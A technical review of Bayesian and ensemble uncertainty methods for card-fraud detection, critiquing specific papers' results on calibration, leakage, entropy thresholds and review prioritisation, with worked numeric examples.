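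Mbuvha, Boulkaibet and Marwala (2019), in *Automatic Relevance Determination Bayesian Neural Networks for Credit Card Default Modelling*, used the same method to predict which credit card customers would default. They describe this as the first use of the method for neural networks in credit risk. Their data covered 30,000 customers in Taiwan, and their network had only five hidden units. They compared the sampler with a method that needs less computation, which fits a single normal distribution around the best weights. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random defaulter scores higher than a random non-defaulter, was 0.778 for the sampler and 0.775 for the normal approximation. The prior made a bigger difference. Both networks had a separate prior variance for each feature, so that training could shrink the weights of irrelevant features. Without separate variances, the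 sampler's AUC fell to 0.708. Hirnschall's prior does not distinguish between features in this way.

Mbuvha and colleagues also conclude that the sampler with separate variances missed slightly fewer defaulters than the method that needs less computation, but their counts suggest it missed slightly more. The labels on the two columns of errors appear to be swapped, because only then is the number of actual defaulters in the test set the same for every model. If they are, the sampler missed 1,225 defaulters and the other method missed 1,207. Mbuvha and colleagues did not compare either method with an ordinary network or measure calibration.

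### Sampling from small batches

The exact method needs the slope over the whole dataset at every step, which is slow for half a million payments. In 2014, Chen, Fox and Guestrin introduced a faster version called stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which estimates the slope from a small random batch. *Bayesian GAN* (Saatci and Wilson, 2017) applied it to the weights of both networks in a GAN, and Hirnschall follows that approach with batches of 2,048 payments.

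A slope estimated from a batch is noisy. Left alone, the noise would keep adding energy and drive the weights towards implausible values. The method therefore adds friction, which removes energy, and injects a controlled amount of random noise so that the weights don't come to rest. With v as the velocity, α as the friction and η as the learning rate, one update is:

v ← (1 − α)v − η∇U(w) + noise with variance 2αη

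w ← w + v

Hirnschall prints a plus sign before the slope of the loss, presumably by mistake, because it would make the loss grow. The method has no accept-or-reject step, so the draws come only approximately from the posterior, and the approximation improves as the learning rate falls.

For example, suppose a single weight w has a normal posterior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the slope at w is w. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the weight starts at w = 2 with no velocity. In the first step, the slope contributes −0.02, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.045. If the noise is +0.03, the weight moves to 2.01, away from the most plausible value. Over many steps the noise averages out, so the slope pulls the weight towards 0, and the weight then fluctuates around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1. Without the injected noise, it would settle at 0, the point estimate.

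With 100 times as much data of the same kind, the slope would be 100 times as steep, and the standard deviation of the wandering would shrink to about 0.1. So the steepness of the slope relative to the noise determines how certain the posterior is.

Hirnschall runs 1,000 rounds of training, updating the discriminator five times and the generator once in each round. Every update adds a set of weights to the collection the program uses to compute the predictive mean.

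The algorithm can run several chains in parallel, each starting from different random weights. If the chains give the same predictions, that is some evidence that they have explored the posterior properly. Different predictions are also informative, because the chains may have found separate peaks, as with payment B earlier. Hirnschall states in the October version that the experiments used only one chain, for efficiency, and judged convergence by whether the losses had stabilised. But the loss can also stabilise in a chain that never leaves the first peak it finds. Training took 13 to 17 minutes, only slightly longer than for an ordinary network, so running a few more chains would have been practical.

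### What Adam does to the sampler

Like Saatci and Wilson, Hirnschall got more stable results by replacing the plain update above with one in the style of Adam, a popular training method. Adam tracks how large each weight's slope has recently been and divides the weight's step by that size, so weights with small slopes move about as fast as those with large ones.

This helps training but interferes with sampling. In the single-weight example, 100 times as much data made the slope 100 times as steep. Adam would divide it by a number 100 times as large, so the update would stay the same. If the injected noise also stays the same, the weight wanders as far as it did with less data. The learning rate and the noise then set the spread of the weights, and the amount of data has little influence. Samplers can use Adam's kind of rescaling if they adjust the noise to match, but Hirnschall does not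 describe such an adjustment.

Multiplying the entire averaged loss by the number of labels would restore its scale in the formula for the posterior, but Adam would divide the factor out again. A correct spread would therefore need both a summed loss and a sampler that preserves its scale. Both points are inferences from the published formulas, and Hirnschall tested neither.

### Results with few labels

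In the first version, Hirnschall randomly assigned 90% of the payments to training and 10% to testing, keeping the share of fraud the same in both. Hirnschall gave the classifiers labels for 0.5%, 0.75%, 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the training payments. The smallest set had 2,595 labels, including 29 frauds, and the largest had 25,946, including 288 frauds. Hirnschall repeated each test five times with different sets of labels, and compared the Bayesian GAN with seven other classifiers, including a random forest and an ordinary network of nearly the same design. All of them received the log-signatures.

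Five measures cover different aspects of performance. Macro F1 averages the F1 score over the fraudulent and genuine classes. PR-AUC is the area under a curve of precision against the share of frauds found, and summarises the whole ranking. Log loss assesses the probabilities, and precision at K assesses the top of the ranking. Cost at K is the full amount of every fraud outside the top K per cent plus 2% of the amount of every genuine payment inside it.

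The table gives the average results for the smallest budget, along with those from the October version, in which no customer appeared in both training and testing. K is 0.5%, and costs are in thousands of euros.

| | Random split: Bayesian GAN | Random split: ordinary network | Random split: random forest | Separate customers: Bayesian GAN | Separate customers: ordinary network | Separate customers: random forest |
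|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.832 | 0.817 | 0.761 |
| PR-AUC | 0.620 | 0.588 | 0.661 | 0.678 | 0.660 | 0.655 |
| Log loss | 0.032 | 0.051 | 0.046 | 0.013 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| Precision at K | 0.883 | 0.833 | 0.819 | 0.628 | 0.616 | 0.596 |
| Cost at K | 79.8 | 96.0 | 146.6 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 17.9 |

On the random split, the Bayesian GAN's macro F1 was 0.002 higher than the ordinary network's. This is no evidence of a difference, because the standard deviation across the five repetitions was 0.024 for both. Comparing the two networks on each set of labels separately might have been more informative, but Hirnschall reports only averages. The random forest had the best PR-AUC.

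The Bayesian GAN's clearest advantage over the ordinary network is in log loss. Predicting the fraud rate of about 1.1% for every payment would give a log loss of 0.061. The Bayesian GAN roughly halves this, and the ordinary network reduces it by a sixth, with standard deviations of 0.002 and 0.004 respectively. The Bayesian GAN also had a lower cost, but cost varied a lot between repetitions, by 9.5 for the Bayesian GAN and 24.5 for the ordinary network.

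The lead of the network with distributions over its weights disappeared as labels accumulated. With 25,946 labels, its macro F1 was 0.858, compared with 0.864 for the ordinary network, and both had a log loss of 0.020.

A smaller experiment in the same paper casts doubt on the results for the smallest budget. To choose a learning rate, Hirnschall trained the Bayesian GAN on three sets of visible labels at each of several settings. With the learning rate used in the main tests and 2,595 labels, macro F1 was only 0.684 and log loss was 0.065, worse than the constant prediction. With 5,190 labels, the two experiments agreed closely. Hirnschall does not explain the gap. The results may depend far more on which 29 frauds have labels than the main table suggests, or training may sometimes fail with so few labeled frauds.

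### The missing comparison

Unlike the Bayesian GAN, the ordinary network has a single set of weights and no generator to help it learn from unlabelled payments. Either difference could explain its higher log loss. An ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time, would also test a GAN with a single set of weights and a sampled network without a generator. Hirnschall ran neither test, and the only experiment labelled an ablation compares ways of splitting the data. The October version calls Bayesian inference "an integral design choice, rather than an optional module for ablation", because a version without it would lack proper uncertainty estimates. That is a reason to include it, but the claim that it also improves predictions still needs a comparison.

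Hirnschall could run a partial test without further training by scoring the test payments with individual sets of weights from the chain and comparing the results with those of the average. The difference would measure what averaging adds when the generator is the same. For squared error, the gain is exactly the average variance of the draws, by the identity given earlier.

Hirnschall describes the classifier as providing "calibrated confidence information", but the only evidence on calibration is log loss, which also rewards a better ranking. Neither version has a reliability diagram, an expected calibration error (ECE) or a count of frauds among the highest scores. Such a check would be especially useful for the October test set, because keeping customers separate reduced its fraud rate to 0.48%, from 1.2% among the labelled training payments. If nothing else differed, a classifier that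 had learned the training rate perfectly would overstate the odds of fraud in the test set by a factor of about 2.5.

### Wide intervals and wrong decisions

Hirnschall measures each payment's spread by the width of the interval that contains the middle 90% of its draws. In both versions, false alarms and missed frauds each had wider intervals on average than correct decisions. In the first version, a randomly chosen error had a wider interval than a randomly chosen correct decision 87% of the time with the smallest budget and 93% of the time with the largest.

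A point estimate contains much of the same information as these figures. Errors tend to occur near the decision threshold, where intervals are also wider for the same variation in z. If z varies by 1 in either direction around 0, the fraud probability ranges from 0.27 to 0.73, but around −4 it ranges only from 0.007 to 0.047.

In the October version, Hirnschall compared interval width with a simpler signal, how close the predictive mean is to 0.5. With 2,594 labels, interval width ranked an error above a correct decision 89.9% of the time and the simpler signal 88.5%, each with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Mutual information did slightly better, at 91.0%. With 25,930 labels, interval width reached 95.2%, and the simpler signal and mutual information both reached 94.8%. The spread therefore added little for finding errors.

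The spread should add little information about errors if the mean is calibrated, because payments with the same mean, like A and B, are then misclassified equally often. A wide interval can indicate extra errors only where the mean is miscalibrated. A more direct test of the spread would compare the intervals with the scores of networks trained on additional labels.

Hirnschall reports that the intervals narrowed as the number of labels grew. This need not contradict the argument about the averaged loss and Adam, because intervals for probabilities can narrow while the weights remain just as uncertain. As a classifier improves, it moves most genuine payments further from the threshold. If z varies by 1 in either direction around −7 instead of −4, the width of the probability range falls from 0.041 to 0.002. The published results are not enough to distinguish this effect from a real reduction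 in epistemic uncertainty, though intervals for z or for the weights could be.

### Confident scores and the ranking

Hirnschall extends the earlier point about overconfident point estimates to the ranking, arguing that a single prediction may place a payment near the top while sampling moves it down.

The paper plots the predictive distributions for four payments: a correct alarm, a false alarm, a correctly approved payment and a missed fraud. The distributions for the false alarm and the missed fraud are both broad. The first has more weight towards low probabilities, and the second extends towards high ones. In both cases, a substantial share of the draws falls on the correct side of the threshold. But Hirnschall chose all four payments as examples of uncertain predictions, and the plots don't include the score that an ordinary network would have given. They therefore don't show that sampling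 corrected a confident score.

Averaging can have the effect that Hirnschall describes. A bank whose only network gave payment B a score of 0.80 would rank it far above payment A, whereas the average puts them level. Averaging can also move a payment up, as it would if the only network had given B 0.02. Downward moves should be more common near the top of a ranking, because a payment often gets there partly through an unusually high draw. Both kinds of move come from using the predictive mean. Hirnschall does not subtract anything for a wide interval, and whether a bank should move uncertain payments up or down its review queue is a separate decision.

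Neither version measures how many payments changed rank or whether those changes were correct. The nearest evidence is precision at K. On the random split with the fewest labels, precision in the top 0.5% was 0.883 against 0.833 (standard deviations 0.044 and 0.055). With separate customers, the difference shrank to 0.012. In the top 0.1%, about 58 payments, both networks had a precision of 0.966, so any correction of overconfident scores made no measurable difference there, although there was little room for improvement.

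### Information that may have leaked

The random split in the first version can put the same customer's payments in both the training and test sets. Each input describes the customer's history, so a customer's 50th and 51st payments have almost the same log-signature. If the 51st is in the test set, the network may have trained on the 50th, or on the 52nd, whose history includes the 51st. About 36% of BankSim customers had at least one fraudulent payment, and those customers had about five on average, so recognising a victim's history could help the network find that customer's other frauds.

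The October version keeps each customer's payments together, so no customer appears in both the training and test sets. The Bayesian GAN still had the best macro F1 at the smallest budget, and its lead over the ordinary network grew from 0.002 to 0.015. Overlapping customers therefore do not explain its advantage. The absolute scores of the two tests are not comparable because their test sets have different fraud rates. The new split also does not test the classifier on later payments, since the training and test payments cover the same six months.

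The risk level is harder to defend. Hirnschall sorts payment categories into five bands by fraud rate: up to 2%, 2–10%, 10–30%, 30–50% and above 50%. A customer's risk level is a weighted average of the bands of their payments. The first version does not say which payments the fraud rates came from. The October version says they came from the training set, which prevents leakage from the test set. But if this means the whole training set, the rates depend on more than half a million labels that the classifier was not supposed to have.

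With only 2,594 labels, a bank could not assign the bands reliably. If two of a category's 50 labelled payments are fraudulent, the observed rate is 4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5% to 14%, which spans three of the five bands. All the classifiers received the risk level, so the comparison between them may still be fair, but their performance with very few labels is probably better than a bank in that position could achieve.

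### A simpler Bayesian classifier

Bayesian fraud detection does not require a neural network. *Bayesian Modeling for Uncertainty Management in Financial Risk Forecasting and Compliance* (Al Mamun, Devnath and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian logistic regression, which has one weight per feature and no hidden layers, because its results are easier to explain to investigators. With so few weights, exact Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is practical. The paper reports that a self-tuning version took 312 seconds for 1,000 draws on an ordinary processor and 6.2 seconds on a graphics processor.

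They describe their fraud data as the European card payments discussed earlier, but their account of the test procedure names a different dataset. The classifier's AUC was 0.953, against 0.93 for the best alternative, a method based on decision trees. At a threshold that flagged about 5% of genuine payments, the classifier found 84% of frauds, but only 3% of its alarms were correct. Most of that low precision comes from the threshold, because at the European fraud rate of 0.17%, even a classifier that found every fraud while flagging 5% of genuine payments would have a precision of 3.3%.

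Al Mamun and colleagues credit the Bayesian method with improving AUC and the share of frauds found, but they did not test ordinary logistic regression. Both methods would probably have given similar average scores, since about 200,000 training payments leave little uncertainty about 30 weights. They also reported no calibration measure for fraud, so the accuracy of the probabilities is unknown.

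## Online card payments: dropout sampling and ensembles of networks

A bank with a working fraud network may not want to replace its training procedure with a sampler. Two simpler methods give many scores per payment with little change to ordinary training. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times, with random units switched off each time, and a deep ensemble runs several separately trained networks. *Uncertainty-Aware Credit Card Fraud Detection Using Deep Learning* (Habibpour, Gharoun et al., 2021) compares both methods, and a combination of the two, on online card payments.

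Mohammadi, Rahmati and Shahedi (2024), in *Novel Approaches in Financial Fraud Detection*, used Monte Carlo dropout on the European card payments discussed earlier. *From prediction to trust* (2025) applied all three methods to car insurance claims.

In the 2021 experiment, the methods marked about two thirds of wrong predictions as uncertain. But their measure of uncertainty depends only on the average score, so a bank could mark the same predictions by setting two thresholds on that score. Half of the payments in the experiment were fraudulent, so the results are a poor guide to performance where fraud is rare.

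### Switching off units at random

Dropout began as a way to stop networks from memorising their training data. At each training step, the program sets the output of some randomly chosen units to zero, so the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. After training, it normally leaves every unit on and produces one score. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed to keep switching units off during scoring as well:

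1. Feed the payment into the trained network.
2. Switch off each unit with the same probability as in training.
3. Record the score.
4. Repeat with a new random choice of units, T times in all.
5. Average the scores to get the predictive mean, and use their spread to measure disagreement.

For example, suppose the last hidden layer has two units, which contribute 2 and −3 to z, and dropout turns each off in 30% of runs. To compensate for the missing units, the program divides the remaining total by 0.7. Both units stay on in 49% of runs, and the score is 0.19. Only the first stays on in 21% of runs, which gives 0.95, and only the second in another 21%, which gives 0.01. In the other 9%, both are off and the score is 0.50. The average score is 0.34, compared with 0.27 from a single run without dropout, where both units stay on and the total isn't divided by 0.7.

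### Training several networks

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, start several networks from different random weights, five by default. They train each network on all the data, in a different random order, with log loss or another proper scoring rule. They then average the networks' probabilities to get the predictive mean.

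They also tried giving each network its own random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement. That worked less well, probably because such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct cases.

An analyst can combine the two methods by training an ensemble and then running each network many times with dropout on. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), a study of brain tumours, used five networks that differed only in their random seeds. During scoring, it switched dropout off for the plain ensemble and on for the combination, and changed nothing else.

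### How the draws relate to a posterior

Gal and Ghahramani prove that dropout training approximates Bayesian inference in a related model, the deep Gaussian process. Training searches a restricted family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. In this family, the weights leading out of a unit either all have their trained values or are all zero. The proof covers networks with dropout before every layer of weights.

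Every draw is the same trained network with some units dropped, so the family is narrow. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the draws therefore stay near one peak of the posterior and tend to understate epistemic uncertainty, especially far from the training data. Dropout could miss the disagreement over a payment like B altogether.

Another problem is that analysts usually fix the dropout rate in advance, whereas a posterior should narrow as data accumulate. If the example had a hundred times as much data and the contributions were still 2 and −3, the four scores would be just as spread out. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argue that when nobody tunes the rate to the data, dropout is more plausibly regarded as an ensemble of networks with shared weights than as a posterior.

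"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles" presented deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian methods. Later researchers interpreted the method in Bayesian terms, because networks trained from different starting weights usually end up at different peaks of the posterior distribution. Networks in an ensemble can therefore disagree about a payment when dropout samples agree. But each network contributes only one point from its peak, and training may not reach the peaks in proportion to their posterior probabilities.

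An ensemble also leaves out the uncertainty due to which cases happened to be in the data. Its networks all learn from the same cases, so their disagreement reflects only randomness in training. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) split epistemic uncertainty into these two parts and estimated both by giving the training cases random weights and training an ensemble on each reweighted dataset. Randomness in training accounted for most of the uncertainty in their experiments. Uncertainty from the data may matter more to a bank with only a few dozen known frauds, where one unusual case can change what every network learns.

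### The 2021 experiment

Habibpour and colleagues used 41,326 payments from Vesta, a company that processes online payments. Exactly half were fraudulent. The 385 features included the amount, the type of card and device, and the time between payments. The researchers used a random 70% of the payments for training and the other 12,398 for testing.

The dropout network had three hidden layers of 256, 64 and 16 units and a dropout rate of 0.3. The ensemble had 30 networks whose layers varied randomly in width (the first had between 256 and 385 units), so disagreement among them also reflects differences in design. Dropout and the combination each used 1,000 passes. The baseline, a single network, was about 90% accurate over 100 evaluations, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

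### The cost of a thousand passes

A buyer at an online checkout waits while the payment company scores the payment. Habibpour and colleagues give no running times, but the layer sizes allow an estimate. One pass through the dropout network takes this many multiplications:

385 × 256 + 256 × 64 + 64 × 16 + 16 × 2 = 116,000

The table assumes a processor that does 10 billion multiplications a second, and that the combination makes 1,000 passes through each of its 30 networks. The paper does not make clear whether the 1,000 passes are per network or in total.

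| | Passes per payment | Multiplications | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 116,000 | 0.01 ms |
| Ensemble | 30 | 3.5–7.7 million | 0.3–0.8 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1,000 | 116 million | 12 ms |
| Combination | 30,000 | 3.5–7.7 billion | 350–770 ms |

The buyer would not notice 12 milliseconds but might notice three quarters of a second. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run at the same time, so that the wait is no longer than for one pass. This does not reduce the amount of computing. Europeans made about 3,500 card payments a second in 2024. Scoring each one with 1,000 dropout passes would keep about 40 such processors busy, and the combination would need between 1,200 and 2,700. Real systems would need more processors to handle peak hours and move data.

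If the program switches off only hidden units, it can do the first layer's multiplications once, because they are the same in every pass. This reduces the total for 1,000 passes from 116 million multiplications to 17.5 million. But Gal and Ghahramani's proof also requires dropout on the input features, so this shortcut does not meet its conditions.

A thousand passes are also more than most payments need. The random error in the predictive mean is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of passes. Payment A's scores have a standard deviation of 0.014, so the error after 50 passes is 0.002. Payment B's scores have a standard deviation of 0.33, so the error is 0.047 after 50 passes and 0.010 after 1,000. Grefsrud and colleagues used 200 passes in their tests on synthetic data and found no significant difference with 50 or 500. A payment company could start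 with 50 passes and run more only when the mean is close to a decision threshold.

### Four kinds of prediction

To test whether uncertainty identifies mistakes, Habibpour and colleagues labeled each test prediction as right or wrong and as certain or uncertain. A prediction is right if the class with the higher average probability is the true one, and certain if its predictive entropy is below a threshold, which they set at 0.4. They call the table of the four combinations an uncertainty confusion matrix. The counts below are estimates for the ensemble, calculated from the published rates, which imply that about 9% of its predictions were wrong.

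| | Right prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Marked certain | True certainty: about 9,700 | False certainty: about 370 |
| Marked uncertain | False uncertainty: about 1,600 | True uncertainty: about 750 |

False certainty is the worst outcome, because nobody has a reason to check the prediction. False uncertainty costs only an unnecessary review. Four rates summarise the matrix:

| | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble | Combination |
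|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions marked uncertain | 63% | 67% | 69% |
| Right predictions marked certain | 84% | 86% | 86% |
| Uncertain predictions that were wrong | 33% | 32% | 32% |
| All predictions in the two "true" cells | 82% | 85% | 84% |

About 32% of the ensemble's uncertain predictions were wrong, compared with roughly 4% of its certain ones, so the marks are informative. But reviewing every uncertain prediction would mean checking almost a fifth of the payments, and about two-thirds of those predictions were already right.

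Habibpour and colleagues concluded from the last row that the ensemble was somewhat better than the other methods. That row is a poor basis for ranking them, because a program that never marked anything as uncertain would put every right prediction in a "true" cell and score about 90%, more than any of the three. The combination found two percentage points more of the mistakes than the ensemble did, but chance could produce a difference of about that size with some 1,100 wrong predictions.

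### Overconfidence in all three methods

The paper's reliability diagrams group predictions by the probability given to the predicted class. If a method is well calibrated, predictions made with 90% confidence should be right 90% of the time. All three methods were overconfident. The combination had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), and dropout had the highest.

Averaging many scores was therefore not enough to correct the networks' overconfidence. The balanced training data cannot explain this error, because the test set had the same share of fraud. At a realistic fraud rate, the score inflation described earlier would add to the error.

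Overconfidence also affects the uncertainty marks. If a payment with an 88% chance of being fraudulent gets a score of 0.93, its entropy falls from 0.53 to 0.37 bits, and the mark changes from uncertain to certain.

### Predictive entropy repeats the score

Payments A and B had the same predictive entropy because entropy depends only on the predictive mean. With two classes, sorting payments by entropy is therefore the same as sorting them by how close their predictive mean is to 0.5.

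The rule marks a payment as uncertain if its average score lies between about 0.08 and 0.92, the two means at which the entropy is 0.4 bits. The paper does not state the unit, but its histograms show entropies close to 1, the maximum in bits. With natural logarithms, the maximum would be 0.69 and the threshold would correspond to means of 0.14 and 0.86.

Habibpour and colleagues interpret high entropy as a sign that the networks disagree. The two invented payments below show how this can go wrong.

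| | Payment C | Payment D |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from 30 networks | 0.10 from all 30 | 0.01 from 28, 0.90 from two |
| Predictive mean | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Predictive entropy (bits) | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Mark at a threshold of 0.4 | Uncertain | Certain |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 0 | 0.22 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0 | 0.26 |

The rule marks as uncertain the payment on which all the networks' scores agree, and passes the one that two networks score as almost certainly fraudulent. The standard deviation and mutual information both pick out payment D. The study had the scores needed to calculate both measures.

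Jain and Bates show that with plenty of data, mutual information (in natural units) is approximately the variance of the draws divided by 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of fraud. The same variance therefore gives higher mutual information when p is close to 0 or 1. This could matter for fraud detection because most payments have a probability of fraud close to 0.

The threshold also largely explains why only a third of uncertain predictions were wrong. With calibrated scores, a prediction is wrong 8% of the time at a score of 0.08 and half the time at 0.50. If the scores were spread evenly between 0.08 and 0.92, about 29% of predictions would be wrong. No calibrated classifier could have more than 50% of its uncertain predictions wrong, although the paper gives 100% as the ideal.

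The 30 networks and the 1,000 passes can still be useful, because averaging can improve the score, and a better score gives better marks. The researchers could have measured that benefit by applying the same entropy threshold to the single network, but they published no such comparison. An investigator who already has the averaged score learns nothing more from the marks. Stripe already uses scores in much the same way, approving payments with low scores, blocking those with high scores and reviewing those in between.

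### Results from half-fraud data

Most of the genuine payments must have been left out of this dataset, and the results would look very different at a natural fraud rate.

Suppose the classifier correctly labels 90% of frauds and 90% of genuine payments. On balanced data, 90% of its alarms would be correct. Among 100,000 payments with the European dataset's fraud rate of 0.17%, it would catch 153 of 170 frauds but raise 9,983 false alarms, so only 1.5% of its alarms would be correct.

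The uncertainty matrix would also have a different meaning. The classifier would make 10,000 mistakes, only 17 of them missed frauds. The share of wrong predictions marked uncertain would then depend almost entirely on how many false alarms the method marks as uncertain. A method could mark all 17 missed frauds as certain and that share would barely change. Habibpour and colleagues do not report the four cells separately for fraudulent and genuine payments, so readers cannot recalculate the results for another fraud rate.

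The uncertain band would also be in the wrong place. Correcting for a fraud rate of 0.17% turns scores of 0.08 and 0.92 from balanced training into probabilities of about 0.015% and 2%. Under the costs assumed earlier, approving every payment in that range is cheapest. The payments worth reviewing would have raw scores above 0.976, and the rule would mark all of them as certain.

Mohammadi and colleagues avoided the problem with entropy by using variance across dropout passes, but they also rebalanced the data. The European dataset contains 492 frauds, yet their 10,000 test payments include 4,504 frauds. Most of these must be copies or synthetic versions, and some probably resemble frauds in the training data very closely. Their classifier found every fraud in this test set, with a precision of 99.8%. Those figures don't measure how well it would find new frauds among hundreds of times as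 many genuine payments.

### Dropout and ensembles since 2021

Most later comparisons favour ensembles. Gillis and Trappenberg's survey, published in July 2026, rates ensembles high for calibration and for recognising unfamiliar inputs, and dropout medium for both. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) attributes dropout's weaker calibration largely to its dependence on the dropout rate.

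According to the survey, however, the ensembles' lead narrows once each network is properly calibrated, and part of it comes from using several times as much computation for training. Adding more than about five networks brings diminishing returns, so the 30 used in 2021 look excessive.

Much of the evidence comes from images, whereas payment data are tables. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) tested dropout sampling and ordinary ensembles on three tabular classification tasks, none of them about fraud. It also tested BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights and have only a few small sets of their own. On familiar data the methods were often tied. On the smallest dataset, of 569 breast cancer cases, the ordinary ensemble was slightly less accurate than dropout.

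Larger differences appeared when the researchers held extreme values of two important features out of the training data for the test set. When predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, BatchEnsemble did best on every measure of uncertainty, followed by the ordinary ensemble and then dropout. For that task, dropout needed 4,610 weights, BatchEnsemble 7,584 and the ordinary ensemble of ten networks 46,100. Gillis and Trappenberg rate BatchEnsemble low because its members were nearly identical in experiments on images. Blørstad and colleagues suggest that this problem may be less serious for tabular data.

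Ensembles do not always outperform dropout. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) predicted how a car's bumper beam behaves in a crash. An ensemble of ten networks understated its uncertainty by more than a factor of two, measured by how often the true value fell within the predicted range. Dropout's ranges contained every true value when the program learned the dropout rates from the data, an approach that Habibpour and colleagues had suggested for future work. The task had only two design variables, so the ten networks' predictions may have had little room to differ. Ranges that contain every true value can also be too wide.

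A single network may be enough if a bank needs only a calibrated score. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) compared one such network with ten other methods, which included Monte Carlo dropout but not an ordinary deep ensemble. The network compares each case with learned typical examples, then rescales its confidence with a single number. On a standard set of images, its ECE was 0.010, against 0.044 to 0.102 for the others. Rescaling alone was one of the ten methods, so it does not explain the result. However, without several draws, such a network cannot show a disagreement like the one over payment D.

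An ensemble is also faster than dropout sampling for card payments. Five networks of the size used in 2021 need 580,000 multiplications per payment, while 50 dropout passes need 970,000 even if the program reuses the first layer. Training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one, but the bank does this in advance, so it doesn't delay payments.

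## Choosing which payments investigators review

A predictive distribution gives a bank a mean and a spread for every payment, but investigators work through a single list. If the bank wants to prevent as much loss as possible today, the order of that list depends only on the mean, the payment amount and the costs. The spread matters when the result of one review will change how the bank treats later payments.

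Researchers have tried reserving some reviews for cases chosen to improve the model. This did not help on card payments at Worldline, but it more than tripled the revenue from inspections in one country's customs records. Both studies measured uncertainty from a single score per case, so neither tested whether disagreement between posterior draws is a better way to choose those cases.

### Ranking by expected loss

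Suppose a bank can only approve a payment or review it, and a review always finds the truth (real analysts make mistakes and differ from one another). If approving a fraud costs the full amount a and a review costs €5, the expected gain from reviewing a payment with fraud probability p is

gain = a × p − 5

If the bank can review 100 payments a day, it should choose the 100 with the highest a × p and skip any with a negative gain. The gain is linear in p, so only the predictive mean matters, and payments A and B tie if their amounts are equal. If both are for €76, reviewing either one gains €17.80. Averaging over weights can still reorder the queue, as Hirnschall argued for the simulated bank customers, but only by changing the mean.

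When payments are ranked by fraud probability times amount, calibration affects their order as well as the thresholds. For example, the classifier trained on balanced data scores a €76 payment 0.999 and a €150 payment 0.99. The raw scores imply expected losses of €76 and €149, so the larger payment comes first. Correcting for undersampling lowers the probabilities to 63% and 15% and the expected losses to €48 and €22, so the smaller payment comes first.

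The rule changes again if the bank can block payments without a review. A review is then worth only what it saves compared with approving or blocking the payment, whichever costs less. The table uses the earlier costs of €76 for a missed fraud and €20 for blocking a genuine customer.

| Probability of fraud | Gain from a review if the bank can't block | Gain from a review if it can |
|---|---|---|
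| 0.10 | €2.60 | €2.60 |
| 0.21 | €10.96 | €10.80 |
| 0.30 | €17.80 | €9.00 |
| 0.60 | €40.60 | €3.00 |
| 0.90 | €63.40 | −€3.00 |

With automatic blocking, reviews are most valuable at a fraud probability of about 0.21, where approving and blocking cost the same. Sending the highest-scoring payments to investigators would waste their time on payments that the bank should block. Reviewing the highest scores first suits a team that has to reach the cardholder before it can act.

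Payments also arrive throughout the day, so a team that waits until midnight to choose which ones to review acts too late. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) describes a threshold that changes with the time and the number of reviews left, so that investigators can review a payment as soon as its score passes the threshold. Review capacity can also change from month to month, so *FraudFox* (2026), a system used in online retail, computes a set of good solutions in advance to let the retailer raise or lower the number of investigations.

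### What one review reveals about the next payment

A review produces a label, which changes the probabilities of the draws. The five draws for payment B start out equally likely. Bayes' rule multiplies each draw's probability by the chance of the investigator's label under that draw, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Score from the draw | Probability of the draw before the review | After finding fraud | After finding no fraud |
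|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20% | 1% | 28% |
| 0.03 | 20% | 2% | 28% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 3% | 27% |
| 0.60 | 20% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 53% | 6% |
| **Fraud probability for an identical payment** | **30%** | **67%** | **14%** |

If the payment is fraudulent, the two high draws receive most of the weight, and the probability that a second identical payment is fraudulent rises to 67%. If it is genuine, the low draws gain weight and the probability falls to 14%. For payment A, the probability is 30.1% after a fraud and 30.0% after a genuine payment, because its five draws made almost the same prediction.

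With m as the predictive mean and v as the variance of the draws, the new probabilities are:

after finding fraud: m + v/m

after finding no fraud: m − v/(1 − m)

For payment B, v is 0.11, so a fraud label raises the score by 0.37 and a genuine label lowers it by 0.16. v is the epistemic part of the variance described earlier, and it determines how far a label moves the score. The aleatoric part has no effect. Before the review, the expected change is zero, because a 30% chance of the larger rise balances a 70% chance of the smaller fall.

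The bank's choice of which payment to review does not bias the calculation as long as it depends only on what the bank has already observed. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) prove in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* that Bayes' rule needs no adjustment in that case.

A label saves money only if it changes a decision. Suppose more payments identical to B will arrive when no investigator is free, so the bank must either block or approve them. At a fraud probability of 0.30, blocking is cheaper, at an expected €14 per payment. If a review of B finds fraud, the bank continues to block. If it finds none, which has a 70% chance, approving the later payments becomes cheaper than blocking them, at €10.77 instead of €17.16 each. The review therefore saves an average of €4.47 per later payment, almost half of the €10.08 the bank would save if it knew the right draw for certain.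 For payment A, the label saves nothing because the bank would block the later payments whatever the investigator found.

The saving for B also disappears if the team has time to review all the later payments, because with these costs review is the cheapest action at 14%, 30% and 67%.
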